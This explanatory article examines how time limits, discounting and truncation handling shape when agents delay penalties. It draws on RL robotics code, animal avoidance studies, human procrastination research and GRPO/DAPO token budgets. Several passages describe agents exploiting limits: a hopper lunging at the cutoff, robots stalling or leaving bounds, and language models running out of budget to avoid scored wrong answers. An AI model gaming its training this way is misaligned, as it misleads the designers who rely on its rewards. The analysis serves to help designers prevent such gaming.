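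With no discounting and two steps left, a car one place from the exit does best to queue first and overtake only if that fails. This gets it out 90% of the time, compared with 88% if it overtakes first. With one step left, overtaking gives it an 80% chance and queueing only 50%. An agent that could observe the time left learned to adapt to it and to its position in this way. Agents that couldn't observe it learned fixed mixtures of queueing and overtaking, which varied with the random seed used in training. The limit encourages risk here because running out of time forfeits the reward, whereas on the ramp it cancels a penalty.

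Pardo and colleagues then added the remaining time to the observations in 19 standard simulated-robot tasks. They trained agents with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, using ten random seeds per experiment. On several tasks at γ = 0.99, the ordinary agent improved as quickly at first but then levelled off, while the agent that observed the remaining time kept improving. As the ordinary agent got better, it fell over less and reached the time limit more often, so it trained on more of the conflicting targets. With γ = 1, the ordinary agent's training often collapsed. A designer who raises γ to 1 to remove the gain from postponing a penalty therefore also needs to deal with the time limit.

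The robots also took advantage of the time limit when they could see it. A one-legged hopping robot, rewarded for moving forward over 300 steps, learned to throw itself forward just before the end. The fall would have come after the cut-off, so the robot lost nothing by it.

After training with bootstrapping in episodes of only 200 steps, the hopper could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Pardo and colleagues trained agents in episodes of 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and tested them over 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off reached far more targets than the one that treated the cut-off as an end.

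These experiments are strong evidence that how the time limit is treated changes what agents learn, and that bootstrapping lets agents learn long-lasting behaviour from short training episodes. They are weaker evidence about stalling before a penalty, because in the larger tasks the agent normally gains something by carrying on. The clearest example of an agent using the limit to escape a penalty is the Last Moment problem, which has only two states.

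### Getting the ending right in code

The training code can only bootstrap correctly if it knows why an episode ended. Until 2022, Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, returned a single flag called "done" after each step. The flag was true whether the robot had dropped the crate or run out of time. A separate field recorded the reason, but many programmers didn't know about it and wrote

target = r + γ·(1 − done)·v(s′)

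This line sets the future value to zero at every time limit. In the standard case with a limit of 100 steps, that alone raises the threshold from 0.04 to at least 0.063, even if the designer meant the limit only as a convenience.

The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* state that a majority of deep reinforcement learning implementations were incorrect for this reason. In July 2022 the foundation also checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a common algorithm that learns the value of each action) and found that only one handled time limits correctly. The sample is tiny, but these were the pages a beginner was most likely to copy.

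Gym version 0.26 and all versions of Gymnasium return two flags instead, "terminated" and "truncated", and the correct line is

target = r + γ·(1 − terminated)·v(s′)

If the robot drops the crate on the same step that time runs out, both flags can be true. The formula then gives the right answer, because nothing follows a dropped crate. The developers considered a special version of "done" that would also carry the reason for the ending, but rejected it because old code would have kept running without errors and without using the reason. The change they made breaks old code, so its owner has to look at it.

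The designer has to choose the flag that matches what the time limit means. Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper reports truncation, so if the deadline is real, the designer has to make the environment report termination instead and add the time to the observations. Gymnasium has another wrapper for adding the time. The Farama Foundation also lists a robot leaving a permitted area as a possible truncation. If the code gives that ending a value of zero, a robot facing a penalty can avoid it by driving out of bounds, which may take much less time than waiting for the time limit.

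Another mistake is to bootstrap from the wrong situation. Many simulators start a new episode automatically when one ends, so the next observation the learner receives may belong to the new episode. Suppose some episodes start on easier ramps, and a fresh start is worth +2 on average. If the code uses that value at the cut-off, the last waiting step counts as −0.05 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.93, and the robot learns to wait for a better ramp. Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* describes a setting for running many environments in parallel that stores the old episode's final observation in a separate field, from which the training code has to fetch it.

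The problem persists in current robotics software. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) investigated why Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience, did worse than PPO at training legged robots in large parallel simulations. They identify one cause as counting time limits as failures, which biased the value estimates. Their code saves the observation from just before the reset and recomputes its value each time the learner reuses that step, because a saved value would go out of date as the estimates and the policy changed.

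Soft Actor-Critic matched PPO on seven robots, with the same reward functions, after this change and three others that improved exploration and helped rewards spread faster through the estimates. The overall result does not show how much of the improvement came from the handling of time limits.

### When the deadline is real

When a deadline is part of the task and missing it carries a penalty, the agent cannot avoid that penalty by waiting for time to run out. It may still put off work that has a negative reward until the last moment.

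In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025) studied this with what they call labour games. A group of agents must complete a fixed number of units of work within a time limit. At each step, every agent chooses to work or idle. An agent receives a small penalty for working and none for idling, but if any work is left at the deadline, every agent receives a larger penalty. The agents see how much work and time remain but cannot otherwise communicate.

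Suppose the job needs 10 units of work and the limit is 20 steps. Schiavone and colleagues prove that an agent willing to do the whole job alone, and unsure what the others will do, idles for the first 10 steps and then works without a break until the deadline. Waiting that long carries no penalty, and another agent may do part of the work in the meantime. If another agent does three units, the first one starts three steps later. They call it critical completion when the last unit of work falls on the last possible step. An agent never starts if doing the whole job would be worse for it than the failure penalty, even if two such agents could easily have shared the work.

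This argument does not depend on discounting. An undiscounted agent with no prospect of help would be indifferent about when to work, since each unit costs the same at any time. A discounting agent has a reason to delay even when no help is coming. Take 10 units that cost 1/12 each, a failure penalty of 1, a limit of 100 steps and γ = 0.99. Discounted to the first step, doing the work immediately costs 0.80, doing it in the last ten steps costs 0.32, and failing costs 0.37. The agent therefore leaves the work to the last ten steps, and it would fail rather than start immediately if those were its only options.

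Schiavone and colleagues tested their theory by training four agents with PPO at γ = 1. The job needed 10 to 12 units of work, and the failure penalty was 1. Two agents lost 1/12 per unit, so either could do the whole job without losing more than the failure penalty. The other two lost 1/6 and 1/2 per unit. Averaged over four training runs, the two agents with the smallest loss per unit each did about half the work, and the other two worked less than once per episode. The group nearly always finished the job and quickly learned to finish at the deadline. The limit was only two to four steps longer than one agent would need to do everything, but two agents working at the same time could have finished in about half the time.

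As a remedy, they cut the penalty for each agent's first unit of work by 90%. The two less capable agents then did around one unit per episode, so the work was spread more evenly, but the group still tended to finish at the deadline. A reward that gets more agents to contribute may therefore not make them start sooner. The game also leaves out a major reason to start early, which is that work can fail or take longer than expected.

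Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, followed psychology students at New York University through the semester of research studies that Chebolu and Dayan simulated. The students got no bonus for finishing early, and there were more than enough studies for everyone. Zhang and Ma calculated the average day on which each student completed the half-hour units of work. They also used each student's choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later to estimate how steeply the student discounted the future.

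Among the 84 students in the analysis, those who discounted more steeply tended to do their work later, with a correlation of 0.28. This link is weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation between students. When Zhang and Ma looked only at the day each student finished, the correlation was 0.21 and no longer statistically significant. This is a reason for anyone measuring delay in an agent to record when it does each part of a task as well as when it finishes.

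Discounting leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the penalty for effort might explain the rest. In *Procrastination in Rational Agents* (2019), Zhang and Ma calculated the best schedule for an agent that decides each day how much to do. If the first bit of effort each day carries the largest penalty, as when a task takes a long time to set up, the agent does best to do everything in one day. When the reward comes only after the deadline, that day is the last one. If each further bit of effort in a day instead carries a larger penalty, it may be better to spread the work out. But when almost all the reward depends on finishing and there are too few days, the best policy is to do nothing. A deadline that is too short can therefore make an agent idle even when effort is the only penalty it has to avoid.

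Chebolu and Dayan added what they call efficacy, the probability that a planned unit of work gets done. When discounting led their simulated students to put off the work, those with high efficacy could safely start later than those with low efficacy. Students who underestimated their efficacy finished earlier than the best plan required. Different combinations of discounting, efficacy and effort reproduced most of the patterns in the records of 173 students, from early finishers to those who did nearly everything in the last weeks. But Chebolu and Dayan chose the settings by hand and compared the curves by eye, so several explanations could fit the same student.

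*Now or later* fits a reinforcement learning model to the students' records of work over the semester. It finds that discounting, effort and efficacy are all important in explaining the delays. The discount factors inferred from the timing of a student's work also correlate with the student's choices about money and with self-reported impulsivity and procrastination. These correlations make it more likely that the discount factors capture something real about the student rather than merely fitting the data.

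A designer whose agent puts off work until late can test the same three influences by raising γ, reducing the penalty for doing the work, and making its success less certain. Each change should shift the schedule differently. An agent that starts late because it reliably finishes on time may need no correction, unless conditions after training are less predictable than the ones it learned in.

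## What animals do when a response only delays a shock

The students may have had several reasons for putting off their research hours, and their records were not enough to separate these reasons fully. Animal experiments come closer to isolating the effect of delay, because an experimenter can let a lever press postpone an electric shock without cancelling it. If a rat keeps pressing the lever, delay alone may be able to reinforce behaviour, meaning that it makes the animal repeat whatever produced the delay.

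### Delay mixed with fewer shocks

The psychologist Murray Sidman devised a standard procedure for studying this. A rat stands on a metal grid with a lever within reach. If it does nothing, brief shocks arrive at a fixed interval with no warning. Each press restarts a timer, and the next shock comes only when the timer runs out. Suppose the shocks come every 5 seconds by default and a press sets the timer to 20 seconds. A rat that never presses gets 12 shocks a minute, while one that presses every 15 seconds gets none.

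In Sidman's procedure, each press by the rat postpones the next shock, and steady pressing prevents shocks altogether. Psychologists call preventing a shock "avoidance" and reserve "escape" for cutting short a shock that has already begun, although for the robot on the ramp, preventing a penalty would count as escaping it. Pressing both delays shocks and reduces their number, so one cannot tell from this procedure which effect keeps the rat pressing.

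Benedict's *Response-Shock Delay as the Controlling Mechanism in Avoidance Behavior* (1973) lists other possible causes of pressing. A press may switch off a warning signal that the rat has learned to fear. It may end a period that the rat fears because shocks usually come at about that time. Or the shock itself may provoke pressing, since animals often press after a shock even when pressing has no effect.

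Sidman thought animals responded because doing so reduced the number of shocks. In a 1962 experiment, he gave rats two levers, each linked to its own shock schedule, such as a shock every 20 seconds for one and every 40 seconds for the other. The rats settled on a single lever, usually the one that removed more shocks. But that lever also produced the longer average delay before the next shock.

Herrnstein and Hineline (1966) made the shocks random so that a rat could not time them. Every two seconds, a shock came with probability 0.3. A press cut this to 0.1 until the next shock. After long training, 17 of 18 rats pressed steadily. Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that a reduction in shock frequency is enough to maintain avoidance.

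A press in this procedure did not guarantee a delay, because one time in ten a shock followed within two seconds. On average, though, the wait for a shock rose from 6.7 seconds to 20. Benedict points out that the experiment therefore does not separate the effects of shock delay and shock frequency, and that shocks might have provoked some of the pressing.

Bolles and Popp (1964) tested whether the delay has to follow directly from the press. They changed Sidman's procedure so that a press made while the default timer was running took effect only after the next scheduled shock. None of their rats learned to avoid shocks, even though pressing could still have reduced the total number of shocks. Lambert and colleagues (1973), however, found that animals pressed to avoid a burst of five shocks even though each press immediately brought one shock. Benedict interprets this to mean that putting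 off a large penalty can outweigh a smaller immediate one.

### Moving the shock without removing it

Hineline (1970) gave rats one shock in every 20-second cycle, whether or not they pressed a lever. At the start of each cycle, a buzzer sounded and the lever came out of the wall. If the rat did nothing, the shock came at second 8, and two seconds later the lever withdrew and the buzzer stopped. If it pressed, the lever withdrew and the buzzer stopped immediately, and the shock came at second 18. All three rats in this experiment kept pressing, on about 80% of cycles.

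In a further experiment, pressing made shocks more frequent. A press produced a shock 8 seconds later, and a new cycle began 2 seconds after that. A rat that pressed one second into the cycle got its shock at second 9 instead of second 8, and its next cycle started at second 11 instead of second 20. The rats pressed at first and then stopped. Hineline argued that the increase in shocks had cancelled the benefit of delay.

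Benedict disagreed. A rat that did nothing waited 8 seconds from the start of the cycle to the shock, and a rat that pressed waited 8 seconds from the press to the shock. If rats compare those two intervals, pressing gained them nothing, and they would have stopped pressing even without the extra shocks.

A discounting learner would behave like Hineline's rats in both experiments. The returns here count each shock as a reward of −1, with γ set at 0.99 per second and cycles that continue for ever. In the experiment with a fixed number of shocks, never pressing returns −5.07 and always pressing returns −4.58, because pressing delays every shock by ten seconds. With the shorter cycles, pressing after one second returns −8.73, so the learner should not press the lever.

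The result depends on how steeply the learner discounts. At γ = 0.8 per second, the next shock gets almost all the weight, and pressing is slightly better even with the shorter cycles, with a value of −0.147 compared with −0.170 for not pressing. An undiscounted learner would have no reason to press in either experiment. The rats' behaviour therefore fits mild discounting, but the main experiment had only three rats, too few to estimate a rate.

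Unlike Hineline's rats, the rats in Gardner and Lewis's *Negative reinforcement with shock-frequency increase* (1976) kept choosing to delay the next shock even though this raised the total number of shocks. As the title suggests, Gardner and Lewis treated the delay as reinforcing despite the increase.

The two findings are compatible if both delay and shock frequency affect how animals respond. A long enough delay could then make up for some extra shocks, but the one second that a fast press gained in Hineline's experiment could not make up for almost twice as many. Gardner and Lewis's result is still evidence against the view that animals respond only to reduce the number of shocks.

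### Letting the rat set the length of the delay

Benedict adapted Hineline's method to find out which delay matters to the rat. In a 31-second cycle, the lever came out and a loud noise began. If the rat didn't press the lever, it got a half-second shock in the tenth second, and the lever withdrew one second later. Pressing the lever made it withdraw and stopped the noise at once. The rats first learned to press in two sessions where a press cancelled the shock. Most then had three sessions where a press delayed it by 19 seconds.

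Benedict then divided the rats into five groups for up to 23 daily sessions of 240 cycles. In the three delay groups, each rat got one shock per cycle whatever it did. The table shows how many seconds into the cycle the shock came after a fast or a slow press.

| Effect of a press | Shock after a press at second 1 | Shock after a press at second 8 | Rats that kept pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant delay | 20 | 27 | 3 of 5 |
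| Longer delay for fast presses | 29 | 12 | 3 of 6 |
| Longer delay for slow presses | 11 | 25 | 3 of 6 |
| No delay | 10 | 10 | 3 of 5, mostly after the shock |
| Shock cancelled | none | none | 5 of 6 |

Nine of the 17 rats in the delay groups kept pressing in almost every cycle. They seldom pressed after the shock, so the shocks were probably not provoking the behaviour. The other eight pressed much less, and many of their presses came in the last second, after the shock. Two of these eight, both in the constant-delay group, pressed less mainly because they started later and later in each session. By the end of a session, they were usually pressing in at least nine cycles in ten.

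Among the rats that kept pressing, timing depended on the schedule. They typically pressed after 0.5 to 3.5 seconds when faster presses delayed the shock longer, and after 4 to 6.5 seconds when slower presses did. When the delay was constant, the rats' typical times varied from about 1 second to about 6. Benedict concluded that when rats press to delay a shock, they time their presses to maximise the interval between press and shock.

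The rats in the slow-press group did not fully maximise the delay, since they could have earned several more seconds by waiting to respond until just before the shock was due. When Benedict added ten seconds to the end of the cycle, after the shock, the two rats tested came closer to the maximum. Their most common response time moved from between 1 and 3 seconds to between 7 and 9. The delay earned by each response time had not changed, so the rats were also sensitive to how soon the next cycle followed the shock.

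The difference between the groups may also come partly from which rats dropped out. Two of the three rats that stopped pressing in the fast-press group had started with slow presses, which earned them short delays. If rats were more likely to keep pressing when their natural speed suited the schedule, the groups could separate even if no rat adjusted its timing. Benedict acknowledged that the data could not show whether the slow pressing or the short delay led these rats to stop.

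One rat in the slow-press group fits the idea that a small gain is not worth the effort. At first it pressed after about a second, which delayed the shock by only about a second, and it pressed less and less. Benedict suggested other reasons why so many rats stopped. The rats were of a different strain from Hineline's. In two of the delay groups, the interval before the shock varied from cycle to cycle, and animals may find an unpredictable shock worse. The rats had also learned that a withdrawing lever meant safety, but the lever now withdrew one second after the shock even if they had not pressed. This may have reinforced whatever else they were doing at the time.

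Cancelling the shock had a more reliable effect than delaying it. One rat had almost stopped pressing when a press only delayed the shock, but its pressing quickly recovered when a press cancelled it. In a follow-up with ten rats, either presses made within four seconds or those made later cancelled the shock, and the rest only delayed it by 19 seconds. When fast presses cancelled the shock, the rats soon sped up. One went from pressing in 7% of cycles to 99%, and its average response time fell from nearly ten seconds to one. When slow presses cancelled the shock, the rats did not slow down, even though some of their presses did cancel it. They may have had trouble learning to wait before pressing.

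Five rats could not affect the shock by pressing and should have stopped, but three kept pressing. Two of them pressed mostly after the shock, while the third pressed before it in about 70% of cycles. Benedict then made each press before the shock bring it a quarter of a second closer. One rat responded by pressing more, until over half its shocks came immediately after a press. Benedict saw it use the lever as a springboard to vault around the walls while the shock was on, so pressing may have helped it dodge the shock even though it made the shock come sooner.

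### A signal that the next few seconds are safe

When a press withdraws the lever and stops the noise, it also signals that no shock will come for a while. *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* (Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues, 2014) tested whether such a signal can itself reinforce pressing. Rats could avoid shocks equally well with either of two levers, but one also produced a five-second sound during which no shock came. The rats pressed that lever more. When the experimenters moved the sound to the other lever, the rats' preference shifted towards that lever. The rats still favoured the lever with the sound after the shocks had stopped.

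In another experiment, Fernando and colleagues played the sound to rats on morphine to make the sound more attractive. The rats later pressed more than a comparison group, but only while pressing produced the sound. Fernando and colleagues interpret this as a habit, in which the sound strengthens pressing when it follows a press but is not the rat's goal in pressing. *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (2024) reports that people also make more avoidance responses to earn a safety signal, if the signal looks different enough from the one used for comparison.

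A rat in Hineline's or Benedict's experiments may therefore have been working for the quiet, lever-free seconds after a press. Those seconds were safe only because the shock came later, so delay is still part of the explanation. A clear sign of safety may help a delay to reinforce behaviour, though rats also learn to press in Sidman's basic procedure, which has no such signal.

### Whether a later punishment weighs less

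If delay makes a shock matter less, an animal should also accept more shock in exchange for food. In *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, Liley, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) gave ten male and ten female rats a choice between one food pellet and three pellets with a mild foot shock. The food always came immediately. The shock also came immediately in the first part of each session, then 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds after the choice in later parts. The last part had no shocks.

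When the shock was immediate, male rats chose the three pellets 18% of the time and females 9%. With a 16-second delay, males chose them 79% of the time and females 42%, almost as often as when there was no shock (83% and 45%). Because the delays always increased in the same order, some of the rise could reflect changes over a session, such as the rats growing used to the shocks.

The rats seem to have connected the delayed shock with their choice. Liley and colleagues measured movement during the delay and found that the rats moved less after choosing the large reward than after choosing the safe one, which suggests that they expected the shock. Both sexes chose the large reward less often when a light stayed on from the choice until the shock, so a reminder restored some of the shock's influence.

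Other rats have accepted much stronger shocks for sweet food when the shock came 6 or 12 seconds after the lever press instead of immediately. The effect varied greatly between animals. The rats that best tolerated immediate shocks were also the most affected by the delay, while the most sensitive rats hardly changed their behaviour until the delay reached 12 seconds.

Liley and colleagues found no correlation between how steeply a rat discounted shocks and how steeply it discounted food, though with 17 rats they could have missed a moderate one. The result doesn't support describing an animal with a single discount factor, as most reinforcement learning agents have. Separate factors for rewards and penalties can also lead an agent to postpone what it planned to do, as the simulated students did.

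*Discounting of Future Rewards and Punishments in Rats* (Zech, Schäble and Kalenscher, 2022) reports results that discounting cannot explain. Rats chose between two arms of a maze that each gave both a shock and food. In one experiment the food came after 21 seconds in both arms, while the shock came after 1 second in one arm and 20 seconds in the other. Discounting favours the later shock, but the rats chose the earlier one 55% of the time.

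That could mean the rats disliked waiting for the shock, but a second experiment suggests otherwise. Rats showed no clear preference between an arm with an early shock and early food and one where both came late. If waiting for a shock were unpleasant, they should have clearly preferred the early arm, since its food also came sooner. In a third experiment, both arms gave a shock after 1 second, and the food came after either 2 seconds or 21. The rats chose the early food only 45% of the time, although almost every theory of discounting predicts that they would prefer it.

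Zech and colleagues propose that a shock makes food that closely follows it less rewarding. This accounts for all three results and could also explain why older experiments disagreed. Rats preferred early shocks in a 1959 study, where food came at the end of the trial, and late shocks in a 1978 study, where food came at the start. In both studies, the rats chose the shock further from the food. Liley and colleagues' results fit as well, because their rats got the food immediately, so a later shock was further from it.

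Zech and colleagues devised the explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested in a new experiment. The preferences were also small, about five percentage points from an even split. The experimenters often swapped the arms between sessions, so the rats had to learn the new arrangement each time, which may have weakened any preference.

### Dread

People often choose to get pain over with. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) had volunteers choose between different numbers of moderately painful shocks to the hand at different times, up to about 15 minutes ahead, and then gave them the shocks they had chosen. The later option had fewer shocks in half the choices and more in the other half, so a person who cared only about the number would pick it half the time. On average, the 33 people in the analysis picked it 29% of the time.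 Twenty-six of them showed dread, preferring the same pain sooner and accepting extra shocks to bring it forward. Eight chose the earlier shocks every time.

Thirty people also made choices about imaginary dental appointments up to 237 days away. Half clearly preferred to go sooner even if it hurt more, and only three clearly preferred to go later. In the shock experiment, the preference for sooner pain was weaker when the instructions described the outcomes as relief from a higher number of shocks. People then chose the earlier option 67% of the time, compared with 74% when the instructions described an increase, even though the possible shocks were the same.

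Story and colleagues compared several formulas for how bad a future pain seems. Ordinary discounting fitted the shock choices worse than a formula that ignored delay completely, after allowing for its extra parameter. The best formula added up the dread felt at every moment of the wait, with dread growing as the pain approached. It set the dread at each moment in proportion to the discounted value of the coming pain. For a pain of size P that comes T steps from now, this can be written as

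total = P × [γᵀ + α(γ + γ² + … + γᵀ)]

Here α is the weight the person gives to dread. As the delay gets longer, the first term shrinks and the sum grows. Waiting makes the total worse when α exceeds (1−γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. With α = 0.02, a pain of 10 counts as 10 now and 16.2 in 100 steps, and the total levels off at 19.8 for very long delays. This levelling matches the volunteers' choices, which changed more between short and medium delays than between medium and long ones.

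Of the 25 volunteers whose choices Story and colleagues could model, two preferred to have pain sooner when the delays were short but later when they were long. Someone like this would rather see the dentist today than next week, but would rather go next year than next week. Discounting the dread as well as the pain produces this pattern.

Standard reinforcement learning has no term for dread. A learner that estimates values does calculate the discounted penalty ahead, which is the same quantity that Story and colleagues use for dread. But that estimate is only a prediction and does not lower the return, so an agent can wait at the top of the ramp with a strongly negative estimate and lose no reward. A designer who wants waiting to lower the return has to add a penalty for each step.

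### Reinforcement learning models of avoidance

Successful avoidance is hard for theories of reinforcement to explain, because nothing follows a press that works. According to two-factor theory, an influential account from the 1940s, the animal first learns to fear a warning signal, and the drop in fear when the signal stops then reinforces the response. Rats in Sidman's procedure get no warning signal. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary* explains that defenders of the theory answered that the passage of time can itself become a feared signal.

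Actor-critic models turn this idea into an algorithm. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* (2014) describes the two parts. The critic learns how good or bad each situation is, and the actor learns which response to choose. After each step, the algorithm calculates a prediction error, which is how much better or worse things turned out than the critic had estimated:

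δ = r + γ·v(s′) − v(s)

A positive prediction error makes the actor more likely to repeat the response. Hineline's experiment with a fixed number of shocks gives an example, if a shock counts as −1, γ is 0.9 per second and later cycles are ignored. At second 3, with the shock due in 5 seconds, the critic's estimate is −0.59. If the rat presses, the shock moves to second 18. One second after the press, the shock is 14 seconds away and the estimate is −0.23. The prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.23) − (−0.59), or about +0.38.

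When γ < 1, a press that delays the shock raises the critic's value estimate, and this rise reinforces the press even though it brings no reward and the shock is still coming. When γ = 1, the estimate is −1 both before and after the press, so the prediction error is zero and the delay does not reinforce the press.

The same mechanism can account for safety signals, because a signal that predicts a safe period has a higher estimated value than the moment before it. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* (2015) simulated lever-press avoidance in male and female rats. Changing two of the model's parameters reproduced the differences between the sexes. In the simulations, a signal between trials could act as a positive or a negative reinforcer, depending on the conditions.

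Avoidance can also outlast the danger. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (2018) describes rodents that got an unavoidable shock about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then switched off the shocks and, at the same time, let the animals jump a barrier to safety. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner. It took about 270 trials before they stayed put past the time when the shock used to arrive.

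The model in that paper reproduces this with a small penalty for each jump. An animal that jumps early never reaches the moment when the shock was due, so it cannot learn that the moment is now harmless. Jumping fades only once the early moments no longer seem bad enough to outweigh the penalty for jumping. A trained agent could do the same. If a designer removes the penalty at the bottom of the ramp and the robot keeps waiting, it may not have gone down since the change and so not have learned that the penalty is gone. Removing the penalty is therefore a fair test for stalling only if the robot tries the ramp again.

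Researchers also train artificial agents with the family of algorithms used in these models. For example, PPO, which several of the experiments on time limits used, has an actor and a critic. But a model can reproduce a rat's behaviour even if the rat learns differently, especially when researchers choose the model's parameters to fit the data.

Animals also react to danger in ways that a standard agent does not. Benedict noticed that rats in the slow-press group seemed to freeze between the press and the delayed shock, and explored normally again afterwards. Lloyd and Dayan (2019), in *Pavlovian-instrumental interactions in active avoidance*, modelled a task in which animals had to act to prevent a shock. Learning from consequences could explain the animals that avoided shocks well, but to explain those that did badly, Lloyd and Dayan had to include automatic reactions to threat that interfered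 with the correct response. Similar interference might explain why some of Benedict's rats stopped pressing, though their task was different.

A motionless rat's behavior is hard to interpret because the rat may be freezing from fear without gaining any delay. An ordinary training algorithm has no built-in tendency to freeze. In the experiments on delay, the rat also had to act to postpone the shock, whereas a robot at the top of the ramp postpones its penalty by doing nothing. Stalling may be much easier to discover than pressing a lever, since an untrained robot can stay where it is by chance, while Benedict's rats needed training with cancelled shocks before they worked for a delay.

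Researchers also don't know the rats' discount rates and have to infer them from choices that dread, safety signals and nearby food may all affect. In a training set-up, the designer knows γ and the size of every penalty, and can calculate whether delaying a penalty increases the discounted return. The proportion of rats that pressed to delay a shock is therefore weak evidence of how often trained agents will stall.

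## Setting turn and token budgets for language models

A designer who trains a language model also knows every reward in advance, so the same kind of calculation applies. The model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and a model trained to reason may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The designer therefore sets a budget, the maximum number of tokens (or turns, for an agent) that one attempt may use. An attempt terminates when the model produces a special end marker. If the model uses up the budget first, the attempt is truncated. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the length of an episode here depends on the model's own policy.

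Many set-ups give a single reward at the end, based on whether the final answer is correct. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models use γ = 1, so delaying a wrong answer doesn't reduce its penalty. But the model can still avoid the penalty if the budget runs out before it answers and the training code doesn't penalize running out.

Yang and colleagues suggest using a discount factor γ below 1 to shorten answers, an effect that Ma and colleagues measured in agents. But if a wrong answer scores −1, a model that is likely to be wrong would have a reason to delay its answer, just as the robot had a reason to stay at the top of the ramp. At γ = 0.9999 per token, a wrong answer counts as −0.82 after 2,000 tokens and −0.14 after 20,000.

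Bootstrapping at the cut-off requires an estimate of an unfinished attempt's value. The algorithms most often used to train reasoning models don't produce this estimate, so the designer has to decide how to treat an attempt that runs out of budget.

### Scoring an attempt against its group

The best known of these algorithms is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, set out how it works. The model attempts the same question several times, and a program grades each attempt. The algorithm then calculates how far each attempt's reward is from the average of its group:

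advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the attempt receives this advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and a wrong one −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages, because the standard deviation and each reward's distance from the mean both double.

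The advantages depend on how often the model succeeds at the question:

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore has no incentive to stall on questions far beyond its ability. It has the most to gain from avoiding a wrong answer on questions it usually gets right.

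Liu, Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation can destabilise training on easy questions, where nearly all rewards are the same and the standard deviation is tiny. Some versions of the algorithm omit this division. In the group with two right answers, a wrong answer's advantage is then −0.25 instead of −0.58, still negative.

### Three ways to treat an unfinished attempt

Now suppose two of the eight attempts are right, three are wrong, and three reach the budget without an answer. The designer can score the unfinished attempts as wrong, mask them, or add a penalty that grows as an attempt nears the limit. If the designer masks them, the code can still count them as wrong when it calculates the group's mean and standard deviation, or it can leave them out of that calculation too.

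| Treatment | Right answer | Wrong answer | Unfinished attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Mask, but count in the group mean | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Mask and leave out of the group mean | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Gradual length penalty | +1.61 | −0.11 | −0.96 |

If unfinished attempts count as wrong, a model can't increase its reward by running out of budget. It also isn't rewarded for being brief when it is likely to fail, since a wrong answer and an unfinished attempt get the same score.

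Masking makes running out of budget better than a wrong answer. Partway through an attempt, let p be the chance that the model will be right if it finishes. The value of acting is then

X = 1.73p − 0.58(1−p)

This is negative when p is below 0.25, the group's success rate. In any group, masking favours running out of budget whenever an attempt is less likely to succeed than the average attempt at that question. If the code also excludes masked attempts from the mean, the success rate among the remaining five is 40%, so running out is better whenever p is below 0.4.

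The algorithm never directly reinforces a masked attempt, but making wrong answers less likely may make the model more likely to continue until the budget runs out. How strongly training counters this depends on whether the code includes masked attempts in the mean. If it does, the five finished attempts have a combined advantage of +1.73, so on balance training encourages whatever they have in common, including finishing. If it doesn't, their advantages add up to zero, and training gives no overall encouragement to finish. A designer who masks attempts should therefore check how the code calculates the mean.

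*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced both masking, which it calls overlong filtering, and the gradual penalty. In its experiments a right answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1, and the hard limit was 20,480 tokens. The penalty applied to the last 4,096 of them:

penalty = 0 for up to 16,384 tokens

penalty = (16,384 − length) / 4,096 for longer attempts, reaching −1 at the limit

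An answer that takes 18,432 tokens is halfway through this range and loses 0.5, so it scores +0.5 if right and −1.5 if wrong. An attempt that reaches the limit without answering scores −2. A right answer never scores below 0, so even a late one scores higher than a wrong one.

The gradual penalty makes running out of budget the worst result, but it also makes a quick wrong answer look better. In the example, three unfinished attempts lower the group mean so much that a short wrong answer has an advantage of only −0.11. If five of the eight attempts ran out, two were right and one was wrong, the wrong answer would have an advantage of about +0.10, and training would encourage the model to guess early. A designer who sees many attempts reach the limit should check whether this is happening before making the penalty larger.

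Combining masking with the gradual penalty can cause a worse problem. If the code masks every attempt that reaches the limit, it discards the largest penalty but keeps the smaller ones just below the limit. A wrong answer at 20,000 tokens scores −1.88, but if the model writes a little more and reaches the limit, the code leaves the attempt out of the update.

### Why mask at all

An attempt may run out of budget because the question needs a long solution. *DAPO* argues that penalizing such an attempt punishes sound reasoning for its length alone and can give the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, so the penalty makes all the correct steps less likely.

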